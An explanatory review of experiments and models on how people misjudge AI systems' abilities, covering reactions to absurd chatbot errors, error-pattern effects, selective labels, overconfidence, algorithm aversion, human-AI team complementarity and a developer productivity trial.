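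The main experiment involved 905 people who were parents, expecting a child or trying to have one. Everyone saw the same three useful answers, followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were reasonable misunderstandings for 451 participants and unreasonable ones for 454. Participants then lowered their estimates of how often Dewey answered correctly. In the group that saw unreasonable misunderstandings, this drop was 80% larger and the drop in trust was 75% larger.

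The kind of mistake participants saw also affected their behaviour. At the end, they could choose a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones (p = 0.005). Within three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second had asked Dewey a question (p = 0.045). These were about 15 and 6 people, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in link choice.

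Parents rated most of Dewey's answers as useful, so some participants turned away from a helpful service because of how its mistakes looked. Both groups were judging the same chatbot, and its overall accuracy did not depend on which mistakes they saw, so at least one group's average estimate was wrong. The less trusting group was not necessarily further from the truth. Someone who doesn't know how a chatbot works may reasonably take a bizarre answer as a warning that it could fail in other unexpected ways. The experiment also had no human adviser, so it cannot show that people react more strongly to absurd mistakes by machines than to similar mistakes by people.

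### Why a more capable model can do worse

Users of a general-purpose model have to guess what else it can do based on what they have seen it get right or wrong. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these guesses the human generalization function. They collected 19,000 examples of such guesses across 79 tasks from MMLU and BIG-Bench, two large collections of test questions for language models. The guesses were regular enough for language-processing software to predict them.

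According to Dreyfuss and Raux, participants generalised from mathematics to physics, but not to literature. This would make sense if people assume that someone good at mathematics is probably good at physics, but not necessarily at literature.

Vafa and colleagues then tested how well language models matched these expectations. When mistakes were costly, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them. An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose people have 100 questions and can see that a small model is weak, so they give it only 20, of which it gets 19 right. A larger model impresses them with a few good answers, so they give it 80, of which it gets 72 right. The total value depends on the cost of an error:

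| Each right answer earns $1 and each wrong answer costs | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $18 | $64 |
| $10 | $9 | −$8 |

The larger model might have got all 20 of the small model's questions right. It does worse when the stakes are high because people trust it with questions it can't answer reliably. A more capable model would not have to do worse if its successes and failures followed the pattern people expected, because they would then know which questions to keep from it. MIT's account of the research, *Large language models don’t behave like people*, says that a mismatch between people's expectations and a model's performance can leave users overconfident or underconfident about where to use it.

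It is unclear how much of this mismatch remains in current models. Dreyfuss and Raux cite OSWorld, a 2024 test of AI agents that operate computers, whose designers found that the agents often struggled badly with tasks people consider simple. In *Nature* the same year, Lexin Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues made the argument stated in their title, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in both studies. The two 2026 experiments described below used errors that the researchers planned in advance, so they show how people react to a given pattern of errors, not whether today's models produce it.

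### Equally accurate machines with different mistakes

In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi held the number of a machine's mistakes constant to isolate the effect of which mistakes it made. The first 305 of their 901 participants judged 50 cases in one of three tasks: guessing whether a person in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would commit another crime, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their date again. Their answers showed which cases people find hard.

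The researchers then built artificial advisers by changing some of the correct answers. Human-like advisers were wrong on the cases that most people got wrong, reversed advisers were wrong on the cases that most people got right, and random advisers were wrong on randomly chosen cases. Within each task, the three kinds were equally accurate. The other 596 participants each worked with one adviser on two sets of 25 cases. They gave an answer, saw the adviser's, and gave a final answer. In the first set, they also learned after each case whether they and the adviser had been right.

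On average, participants estimated accuracy at about 74% for human-like advisers, 72% for random ones and 68% for reversed ones. If the groups were of equal size, the true average was about 75%, so participants judged the human-like advisers almost correctly and underestimated the reversed ones by about eight points. They also found human-like advisers the most predictable and reversed ones the least.

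All of these advisers were machines, so the differences must have come from the pattern of mistakes rather than the label "machine". Only a full reversal of the human pattern clearly lowered perceived accuracy. Random mistakes made an adviser seem less predictable than human-like mistakes did, but not significantly less accurate. ChatGPT's mistakes in mathematics were about equally common at every level of difficulty, so they resembled the random pattern more than the reversed one.

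Even the penalty for reversed mistakes may not come from an inference about ability. A reversed adviser fails easy cases but passes hard ones, and the two kinds of evidence can cancel out. In the example of strong and weak people, someone who passes one task and fails the other has a 37.5% chance of being strong, whether the task they failed was the easy one or the hard one. More generally, under the logistic formula, only the number of correct answers matters for estimating ability when everyone attempts the same tasks. An observer who used that formula would have rated all three kinds of adviser the same.

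Participants may instead have taken an adviser's agreement with them as a sign of accuracy. Their first answers matched a human-like adviser's in about 74% of cases and a reversed adviser's in 43%. Or they may have remembered the mistakes that looked absurd and forgotten the hard cases the adviser got right. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also had no human adviser with reversed mistakes, so it can't show whether people would judge such a person just as harshly.

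When an adviser disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 43% of the time if it was human-like and 26% if it was reversed. But they were better at rejecting the reversed adviser's bad advice. In the fitted averages, they accepted its advice in 36% of disagreements when it was right and 12% when it was wrong, compared with 47% and 34% for a human-like adviser. Mistakes on easy cases are easier to catch because people usually know the answer.

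### A null result from 2026

Papenmeier and colleagues (2022) found that people thought a predictive model less accurate when it made mistakes on tasks described as "easy" than on those described as "difficult" or "impossible". Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected people to avoid a tool that failed at easy tasks. Their 577 participants watched a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions attempt ten diagrams, in order of increasing or decreasing complexity. It failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex.

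Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and they paid it and used the tool only if they had bid at least that much. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants bid an average of 23 cents when the failures were on simple diagrams and 25 when they were on complex ones, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.161). Anthis and colleagues designed the experiment to detect a gap of about five cents, so it could have missed a smaller one.

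This is weaker evidence against projection than it first appears. A tool that failed at the five simplest diagrams had succeeded at the five most complex, so its failures and successes could cancel out, as with the reversed advisers. But in the mathematics experiment, participants saw only one result before revising their estimate, so nothing offset a failure on an easy problem. The average bid could also hide what participants had learned. Someone who noticed that the tool failed only at simple diagrams might bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving her average unchanged.

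Some of the other results were closer to what Anthis and colleagues had expected. Failures on simple diagrams lowered participants' opinions of how useful AI is to them more than failures on complex diagrams did (p = 0.036, one-sided). Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five failures on simple diagrams bid less than those who saw five on complex ones. This result comes from an exploratory analysis of many subgroups, so it needs a new test. If it holds up, people who already know that AI can fail at simple things may be less likely to assume that it finds the same tasks hard as humans do.

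They propose that people care about whether a tool's pattern of mistakes matches what they expected and how clearly they can see the pattern. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people readily rely on it because they know what it can do. In this experiment, the diagrams came in order of complexity, which made both patterns easy to see. Anthis and colleagues expect that mistakes without a visible pattern would put people off more than mistakes on easy tasks.

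### Carrying an opinion from one task to the next

Many people now use one assistant for very different tasks, so a mistake in one can affect what they expect in another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 participants use a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. The AI's accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks.

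Participants carried their opinions of the AI from one task to the next. A person whose final estimate of the AI's accuracy in one task was ten points higher began the next task with an estimate three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would reset her beliefs for each task. That seems too strict, since the same system performs all three tasks and its skill at one could be evidence of its skill at the others. Part of the link may also reflect stable differences between people, because someone generally optimistic about AI would give high estimates in every task.

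Within each task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. If the evidence justified raising an estimate from 60% to 70%, they would typically raise it to about 65%. Biswas and colleagues did not test projection directly, because they varied the AI's accuracy and not how hard its failed tasks were for humans. But slow updating would prolong the effects of projection. On these figures, a person who lowers their estimate of an assistant's accuracy by 20 points after it misses an obvious spelling mistake would start a new task, such as planning a trip, with an estimate six to eight points lower than otherwise. They would then need about twice as much evidence as an ideal learner to correct it.

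## Why can people fail to notice that a machine is better than they are?

A person who supervises a machine can fail to notice that it is better than she is because she partly controls which evidence she gets. She may only find out how a case turned out if she followed the machine's advice. With continuing evidence, even a slow learner would eventually notice. She may also overrate herself or judge the machine too harshly for its mistakes.

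Suppose a machine and its supervisor each give a yes-or-no answer in 100 cases. They disagree in 20, and she overrides the machine every time. She never learns how those 20 cases turned out.

| | Cases | Machine right | Supervisor right | Does she see the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 80 | 72 | 72 | Yes |
| She overrides | 20 | 12 | 8 | No |
| Total | 100 | 84 | 80 | |

She would have got four more cases right if she had never overridden the machine. She sees it succeed in 72 of 80 cases, or 90%. That is six points above its true ability, so she overestimates the machine and still doesn't notice that it is better than she is. She can't tell from the 80 cases who is better, because she and the machine gave the same answer in all of them. If she assumes that she was right every time she overrode it, she will credit herself with 92 correct answers.

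Machine learning researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart disease, notes that medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias. If doctors confirm the diagnosis only in selected patients, their estimate of a test's accuracy can be wrong.

### A doctor who never makes up her mind

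*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a person who supervises a machine. She decides whether each of a long series of cases needs action, for example as a doctor deciding whether patients need biopsies. She and the machine both judge every case, and both sometimes make mistakes. She knows how accurate the machine would be if it were better than she is, and how accurate it would be if it were worse, but she doesn't know which is true.

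In this model, the doctor always does what seems best for the current patient and never experiments to test the machine, because the stakes are high. She orders a biopsy when the chance that the patient needs one reaches a fixed threshold. The biopsy shows her whether the machine was right, and she updates her belief about the machine by Bayes' rule. If she sends the patient home, she learns nothing and her belief stays the same, whether or not she overrode the machine.

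In an example with invented numbers, 20% of patients need a biopsy, and the doctor performs one whenever the chance that a patient needs it is at least 20%. She correctly judges 80% of the patients who need a biopsy and 80% of those who don't. A better machine would correctly judge 90% of each group, and a worse one 70%. With these figures, the model implies that when she and the machine disagree, she should follow the machine if it is more likely than not to be the better kind, and otherwise follow her own judgment.

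Say the machine really is better and she currently trusts it. Out of 1,000 patients, it flags 180 of the 200 who need a biopsy and 80 of the 800 who don't. She performs those 260 biopsies. Each correct flag multiplies the odds that the machine is the better kind by 0.9/0.7, and each false alarm multiplies them by 0.1/0.3. In logarithms, the total change is

180 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 80 × ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 45 − 88 = −43

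Her trust therefore falls, although the machine is performing as a better machine should. The machine also correctly cleared 720 patients, but she sent them home and never found out that it was right. If she had learned the outcome for all 1,000 patients, the total would have been about +116.

Once she thinks the machine is probably worse, she performs biopsies on the patients she flags herself. She can now check some of the machine's negative answers too, and her opinion of it recovers:

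| What she thinks of the machine | Biopsies per 1,000 patients | Machine right | Machine wrong | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably better | 260 | 180 | 80 | −43 |
| Probably worse | 320 | 288 | 32 | +37 |

Her belief about the machine swings back and forth forever, because trusting it produces evidence against it and distrusting it produces evidence in its favour. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this happens whenever the machine is better than she is and cases that need action are rare enough. With the accuracies in this example, the cut-off is about 33% of cases, and above it she learns that the machine is better. If the machine is worse than she is and more than about 65% of cases need action, she may become permanently convinced that it is better.

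The supervisor handles each biopsy result correctly, but she isn't fully rational, because she ignores the cases whose outcomes she never sees. In an appendix, de Véricourt and Gurkan show that she does learn the truth if she uses those cases too. A better machine would flag about 260 patients in every 1,000 and a worse one about 380, so she could tell which she had by counting the flags. In the example, she would learn the truth even if she gave the unverified cases only about a third of their proper weight.

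A real doctor would find this harder, because she would seldom know how accurate the two possible machines were or exactly how common the disease was. The model also can't show how often real supervisors ignore unverified cases, which would take experiments to find out. But it does offer one explanation for some overriding. *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, the business school ESMT Berlin's announcement of the research, notes that people who systematically override an algorithm aren't necessarily averse to algorithms.

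### Overrating oneself

People who judge a machine correctly can still fail to notice that it is better than they are if they overestimate themselves. The robot and computer groups that Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021) describe in *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence* are probably the same ones as in their 2023 distance experiment, since the group sizes and results match.

In the earlier paper, the partner's average error was about half the participants', and all 50 participants did worse than the partner, but nobody told them this. Participants with the computer rated their own accuracy 0.76 points above the computer's on the ten-point scale. Those with the robot rated themselves only 0.16 points higher, so they are better described as seeing no difference. Neither group's first estimates improved over 66 rounds of seeing the partner's more accurate ones.

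How participants treated disagreement helps explain this. They gave their partner's estimate less weight the further it was from their own, especially when the partner was a computer. People who assume they are roughly right will take a distant answer as a sign that the other party is wrong. But when the other party is more accurate, a large gap usually means that their own estimate is far off, so participants discounted the advice most when they most needed it.

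Later in the experiment, the partner sometimes made the final decision, and Zonca and colleagues varied how far it moved towards the participant's estimate. Participants rated the partner lower relative to themselves when it moved further. If this holds more widely, a machine that defers to its users will seem less competent than it is.

People also overrated their own information in an online fact-checking experiment reported in *AI Design Sufficient Statistics* (2025). They responded too little to an AI's predictions, more because of this overconfidence than because they underrated the AI. Correcting only their beliefs about the AI would have left most of the problem.

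People can remain overconfident in this way even when they are told plainly how good the machine is. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) asked people whether short accounts of events such as operations and car accidents were true or false. Each account came with the verdict of a fictitious AI. Some participants were told that the AI was 54% accurate and others that it was 89% accurate. The analysis covers only the 373 participants who passed checks that included recalling this figure.

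At the end, participants compared their own performance with the AI's on a scale from 1 (the algorithm is better) to 10 (I am better). The average was 6.51 with the weak AI and 5.95 with the strong one. The midpoint is 5.5, so even people with the strong AI rated themselves slightly better than it on average. The strong AI was 35 percentage points more accurate than the weak one, but the average ratings differed by only about half a point. According to the meta-analyses that Loconte and colleagues cite, untrained people detect lies no better than chance, so participants should have rated themselves about equal to the weak AI and far worse than the strong one.

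Participants apparently overrated people in general as lie detectors, so vanity doesn't seem to explain their error. When they compared the AI with the average human, they favoured the human slightly more than they had favoured themselves (6.67 with the weak AI and 6.06 with the strong one).

Participants with the strong AI also did worse than the AI would have done alone. They scored 0.76 on an index of how well they told true accounts from false ones, while the AI scored 0.90. Those who thought they were better than the AI moved further from its verdicts, but they rated themselves after the task, so disagreeing with the AI may have shaped that belief. Participants weren't paid for accuracy, which may have made it easier to follow a hunch.

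The paper is titled after its finding that people moved further from the AI's verdict when the AI was more confident that an account was a lie. The response scale may partly explain this, since a verdict near the end of a scale leaves more room to move away. But the scale can't fully explain it, because the distance did not grow in the same way when the AI was confident that an account was true.

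People don't always rank themselves above machines. In the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues, workers who received no feedback rated an AI partner well above themselves. One plausible reason is that people usually know when they can't answer a trivia question, such as who painted a picture, but get no such signal when they misjudge a distance or believe a liar.

### Holding mistakes against a machine

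People may refuse to use a machine even after seeing it outperform a human. In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to choose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform the human. The experiments popularized the term "algorithm aversion" for choosing human judgment over an algorithm that performs at least as well.

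The standard explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. According to *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, each mistake an overseer perceives makes her more likely to reject the machine's output. But a person who wrongly believes a liar will see the machine's correct verdict as a mistake, so overrating one's own ability can increase algorithm aversion.

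Overreacting to mistakes also makes the problem of missing evidence worse. In one version of de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, the supervisor gives the machine's mistakes extra weight. In the biopsy example, her belief keeps rising and falling as long as she counts each mistake as no more than about two. If she gives mistakes more weight than that, even the record she sees while distrusting the machine, with 288 correct answers and 32 mistakes, lowers her opinion of it, and she ends up certain that the better machine is worse than she is.

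It is less clear that people generally judge machines more harshly than humans for the same mistakes. In Boorman and colleagues' betting experiment, recent results affected bets on people and algorithms to a similar degree. Someone may also choose the human while knowing that the algorithm is better on average, because they hope a person will get this case exactly right.

Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. Participants estimated numbers, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then received advice. They moved their estimates further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

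The two findings are compatible because the participants had seen different things. Those who rejected the model in the 2015 experiments had seen it make mistakes. Those in the 2019 experiments received advice without first seeing the adviser fail, so they had to rely on their expectations. If people expect a machine to be nearly perfect, they may prefer it at first and then be disappointed when it succeeds 85% of the time, even if a person would succeed only 70% of the time.

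How much people favor a machine also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgment instead of another person's. This fits the results for distances and lies, where participants had to choose between a machine and themselves. The study also found that professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did.

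The type of task may also matter. Loconte and colleagues cite research in which people conformed more to an AI when counting dots and more to other people when interpreting the emotions in an abstract image. They suggest that detecting lies may feel subjective enough for people to trust their own judgment. In the distance experiment, where the answer was objective, the lack of feedback and the competition with people's own estimates seem more important.

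### When a newer model replaces the old one

A correct judgment of a machine can also become wrong after someone replaces the machine. Software companies often release a new model under the same name and with the same interface, so users may treat its answers as more evidence about the old one.

Suppose a user gets 80% of cases right herself and has watched an old model get 70 out of 100 right. A new version gets 90%. If she pools the two records, her average estimate after n answers from the new version is

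(70 + 0.9n) / (100 + n)

Her estimate of the machine's accuracy reaches 80% only after 100 new answers. Until then, she will think she is better than the machine, even though it is ten points better than she is. If she gave the old record the weight of only ten answers, she would need only ten new ones.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people pool records too readily. In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants carried their opinions of an AI from one task to the next and then updated them too slowly. But they used the same simulated AI for several tasks, and it was never replaced with a newer version. Users might carry over more of their opinion when the task stays the same, or less if they know the model is new.

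Discarding the old version's record isn't always right either, because the new version may share its weaknesses. But an update can also make a model worse at a particular task, and the old record would then make the user trust it too much. How much of the record to keep depends on how similar the versions are, which she can seldom tell from their names. If she also overrides the new model in a third of cases and never learns how those turned out, she will need about 150 cases to see 100 outcomes.

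## What do wrong beliefs about an AI teammate's ability do to a team?

When a user and a new model disagree and she has to pick one answer, she should take the model's if it is more likely to be right than her own. Underrating the model therefore makes her less accurate only if it changes which answers she accepts.

Suppose a person works on two equally common types of task and gets 70% right on both. Her machine teammate gets 90% right on one type and 40% on the other, which averages 65%. She has no other clue about which answers are right, so the team's score depends on what she believes about the machine:

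| Belief about the first type (true: 90) | Belief about the second type (true: 40) | What she does | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | Follows the machine on the first type only | 80% |
| 75 | 60 | Follows the machine on the first type only | 80% |
| 65 | 65 | Never follows it | 70% |
| 75 | 75 | Always follows it | 65% |

The person who expects 65% on both types is exactly right about the machine's average, so her bias is zero, but her team scores ten points less than it could. The person who expects 75% and 60% is wrong about both types and slightly wrong about the average, but her team loses nothing because she still knows where the machine is better than she is. Knowing where a machine fails therefore matters more here than knowing its average. Knowing the average would be enough only if the machine were better than her at both types of task, or worse at both.

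### Learning where a machine fails

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how well people learn a machine's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. They call a person's idea of that line her mental model. Online workers played a game in which objects moved along an assembly line and a machine called Marvin judged whether each one was defective. Workers could accept Marvin's answer or press a button to compute the right one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right, since at 80% the expected gain (0.8 × 4 cents) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 16 cents).

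In one version, Marvin failed only on small circles. One worker learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She later made another mistake on a small red one before she worked out that colour didn't matter. On average, workers' choices came closer to the best possible ones as they played.

Workers earned less when the rule behind the failures was more complicated, such as "red squares or small circles" instead of "red squares". They also tended to earn less when the objects had more features. Failures that only partly followed a rule were harder to learn too. The share of workers who made the best choice rose over time when Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and never on others, but it stayed near half when Marvin failed on 85% of those objects and 15% of the rest. In that last version, though, accepting an object outside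 the rule earned only one cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so workers lost little by being cautious.

This is fairly good evidence that wrong beliefs caused the losses, because the experimenters controlled the pattern of mistakes and workers didn't need any skill at judging the objects. But Bansal and colleagues inferred beliefs from choices instead of asking about them. Each version had only 25 workers, and the analysis left out the lowest-scoring quarter.

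The result doesn't depend on what AI could do in 2019, because the experimenters controlled Marvin's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues also describe their earlier finding that a more accurate update can make a team perform worse when the new version fails on cases where users had learned to trust the old one.

### Do teams beat their better member?

In the example, a person who knew the machine's strengths reached 80%, which neither she nor the machine could reach alone. Researchers call this complementarity. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for it in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

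Across 370 effect sizes, human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Teams outperformed both members when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Three of the experiments used the same design with different tasks. In two of them, the AI had the same accuracy but the teams had very different results:

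| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own answer and when to trust the AI's. This would mean the people judging hotel reviews were poor at telling whose answer to trust. But this is a hypothesis, because the meta-analysis did not measure what people believed about the AI.

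The same habit could also have produced both the gains and the losses, even if people understood the AI equally well in every experiment. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Someone who mostly keeps her own answers and takes the AI's when she is unsure will usually do somewhat better than she would alone. If she was already better than the AI, the team beats both members, but if she was much worse, the team still falls short of the AI.

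The losses were also specific to tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19) but not significantly different from zero. The effects for the two kinds of task differed significantly. A writer can keep one paragraph of an AI's draft and replace the next, so the rule of taking one answer or the other fits writing less well.

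All of these systems date from before mid-2023. As machines outperform people at more tasks, more teams should fall into the group where the AI alone did better, unless people also get better at relying on it.

### Beliefs about oneself

The decision rule compares the person's ability with the machine's, so she can also go wrong by misjudging her own. If the person in the example knows the machine's scores exactly but thinks she gets 95% right herself, she will never follow the machine, and the team will score 70%.

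Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, studied such errors by asking 732 people to estimate the chance that each of 160 photographed people was over 21. They randomly chose 493 participants to see an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. These participants knew the AI was more accurate than the average person but less so than the best. They received no feedback on their answers.

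On the photographs they judged without AI help, about four in five participants overestimated their own accuracy, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points.

The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%, but 68% of the people who had its help did worse than they would have by always following it. Among people of equal ability, those who judged themselves one standard deviation more accurately gained about 1.4 points more from the AI. People who were poor at the task and knew it gained the most, nearly ten points.

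The errors fit the decision rule. Overconfident people did relatively worse on photographs the AI got right, as they would if they overrode it too often, while less confident people did relatively worse on those it got wrong, as they would if they followed it too often.

The experiment shows that the AI's help caused the average gain, because the researchers assigned it at random. The evidence that accurate self-judgment caused the extra gain is weaker, because people already had that trait and may also have differed in how carefully they worked. Caplin and colleagues checked some other explanations. The result held when they accounted for scores on a reasoning test, and people with better self-judgment were no more accurate without the AI.

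In their experiment, AI help narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker performers by 34%. They estimate that it would have narrowed the gap by 61% if everyone had judged themselves perfectly. This estimate needs more caution because it assumes that people whose beliefs were corrected would use the AI as well as people who already judge themselves correctly. The experiment didn't test that assumption, since it didn't correct anyone's beliefs.

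### Does it matter whether people think the teammate is human?

*Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate*, a Carnegie Mellon University summary, describes two studies in which people worked with an AI teammate to solve chess puzzles or design a truss, a framework of connected bars. The researchers told some participants that the teammate was another person. Participants accepted its decisions more often when they knew it was an AI. Joint performance depended on how good the teammate was, but did not differ significantly with what participants were told.

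This is possible because following a partner more often raises the team's score only if the extra advice is right more often than the person's own answers it replaces. The effect may also have been too small for the studies to detect.

Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2023), in a journal article from the same research, also found that people rated a low-performing teammate as more competent and more helpful when they thought it was human. The AI behind both labels was equally weak, so people misjudged it under at least one label. Yet they accepted the supposed human's decisions less often. As in the meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues, thinking less of a machine did not mean relying on it less. The study found no measurable loss for the team alongside this wrong belief about ability.

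Knowing who is a machine may matter more when people choose their partners. Jiang (2025) reports three experiments with 975 participants in which the bots were more generous and cooperative than the humans. When the experimenters hid which partners were bots, people did not favour the bots, because they attributed the bots' behaviour to humans and vice versa. When the experimenters revealed the bots, people chose them less often at first, but the bots gradually overtook the humans as participants learned how each kind of partner behaved. The experiments concern cooperativeness, however, rather than ability.

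### Counting the same evidence twice

People can combine their own answer with a machine's instead of choosing between them, but then they need to know how much of the machine's evidence they already have. Treating shared evidence as independent is a mistake called correlation neglect. Suppose a person has two clues to a yes-or-no question. A textbook favours "yes" by odds of 3 to 1, and her own observation favours "no" by 4 to 1. Together they favour "no" by 4 to 3. An AI that has only read the same textbook recommends "yes" at 3 to 1. If she treats this as fresh evidence, the odds become 9 to 4 in favour of "yes" and she switches, although she has learned nothing new.

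Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a mathematical model of it. The worker's evidence and the AI's evidence each have a strength, H and A, measured in log odds. Someone who ignores the overlap completely decides according to whether this sum is positive or negative:

H + βA

β is the weight the worker puts on the AI. Kong and colleagues call it trust, although it is closer to what other researchers call reliance. In the model, a fully rational worker with an AI never does worse than either would alone. A worker who ignores the overlap between her evidence and the AI's can do worse with the AI than without it. For example, their formula implies that someone who is right 76% of the time alone would fall to about 75% with an AI that is right 67% of the time, if she gave the AI full weight and already had 90% of its evidence.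 With the same overlap, her accuracy falls as the AI's accuracy rises from 50% to about 65%, because a more capable AI gives her more evidence to count twice. Above that, her accuracy rises again as the AI's new evidence begins to make up for the double counting.

Low trust can protect such a worker. If the person with the textbook gave the AI's advice a quarter of its full weight, the odds would still slightly favour "no". Telling her to trust the AI more would make her decision worse unless someone also told her where its advice came from.

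These results are theoretical. To see what people do in practice, Kong and colleagues analysed data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers first answered alone, then saw a response from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

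Workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with AI help. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, significantly less than the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone. Workers with Llama reached 79.5%, about the same as the 78.7% that Llama scored alone. The GPT-4o result agrees with the earlier meta-analysis, in which teams did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people.

Kong and colleagues estimate that workers gave the AI only 0.285 of the rational weight, with a 95% interval from 0.246 to 0.322. At that weight, a worker treats an answer with a 90% chance of being right as if the chance were about 65%. Double counting the evidence that workers shared with the AI seems to have mattered much less. Only about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's overlapped with the workers' own, and the data ruled out workers ignoring the overlap completely.

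The estimate comes from a model in which workers know how accurate the AI is and discount its advice for some other reason, so it doesn't show that they thought the AI was bad. The standard of comparison is also very demanding, because Kong and colleagues worked out the AI's accuracy on each question from up to 50 attempts, whereas a worker saw a single response. A worker who couldn't tell whether the AI would get a question right 95% or 55% of the time had good reason to give its most reliable answers less weight than someone who could.

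A simulation helps show how much the low weight reduced accuracy. When workers disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed it about 70% of the time. A rule that used the workers' confidence and the AI's accuracy on each question would have followed it about 92% of the time and raised the team's accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the same method lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues think this is because workers could read Llama's reasoning and reject bad answers, which the simulated rule couldn't do.

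### Can a better machine make a team less productive?

A belief about a machine also affects how much effort people put into checking or improving its work. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker with limited time who decides how much to spend on each project. Spending more time on a project makes it more likely to succeed, but she can then finish fewer projects.

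An invented example shows how a better AI can then do harm. Suppose a worker has ten hours and can spend one or two on each report:

| | Reports that succeed after one hour each | Reports that succeed after two hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller AI | 30% | 90% |
| Larger AI | 40% | 95% |

With the smaller AI, she does best by spending two hours on each of five reports, and 4.5 of them succeed on average. The larger AI is better in both columns, and with it the same plan would produce 4.75 good reports on average. But if she believes that 80% of reports will now succeed after one hour, she will write ten and expect eight good ones, when on average four will succeed.

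Qi and Wang prove that in their model a larger AI always raises total output if workers judge its ability correctly. If workers overestimate its ability, a larger AI can lower output over some range of sizes. If they underestimate it, output still rises with the AI's size, but more slowly, because they spend too long on each project.

When the company pays for the AI on every project, however, workers who judge the AI correctly may take on more projects than is profitable for the company. Workers who underestimate it take on fewer, so correcting their belief can reduce profit even though it raises output.

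The model is built so that wrong beliefs cause the losses. It therefore can't show how often workers hold such beliefs or whether they cut their effort in response. Qi and Wang cite a trial with software developers as one motivation for the theory.

### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran that trial for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. Before each task, they predicted how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 and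 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected it to shorten their tasks by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger time savings.

Experience did little to correct the developers' belief. Each developer did a given task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. The supervisor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model similarly lacked evidence.

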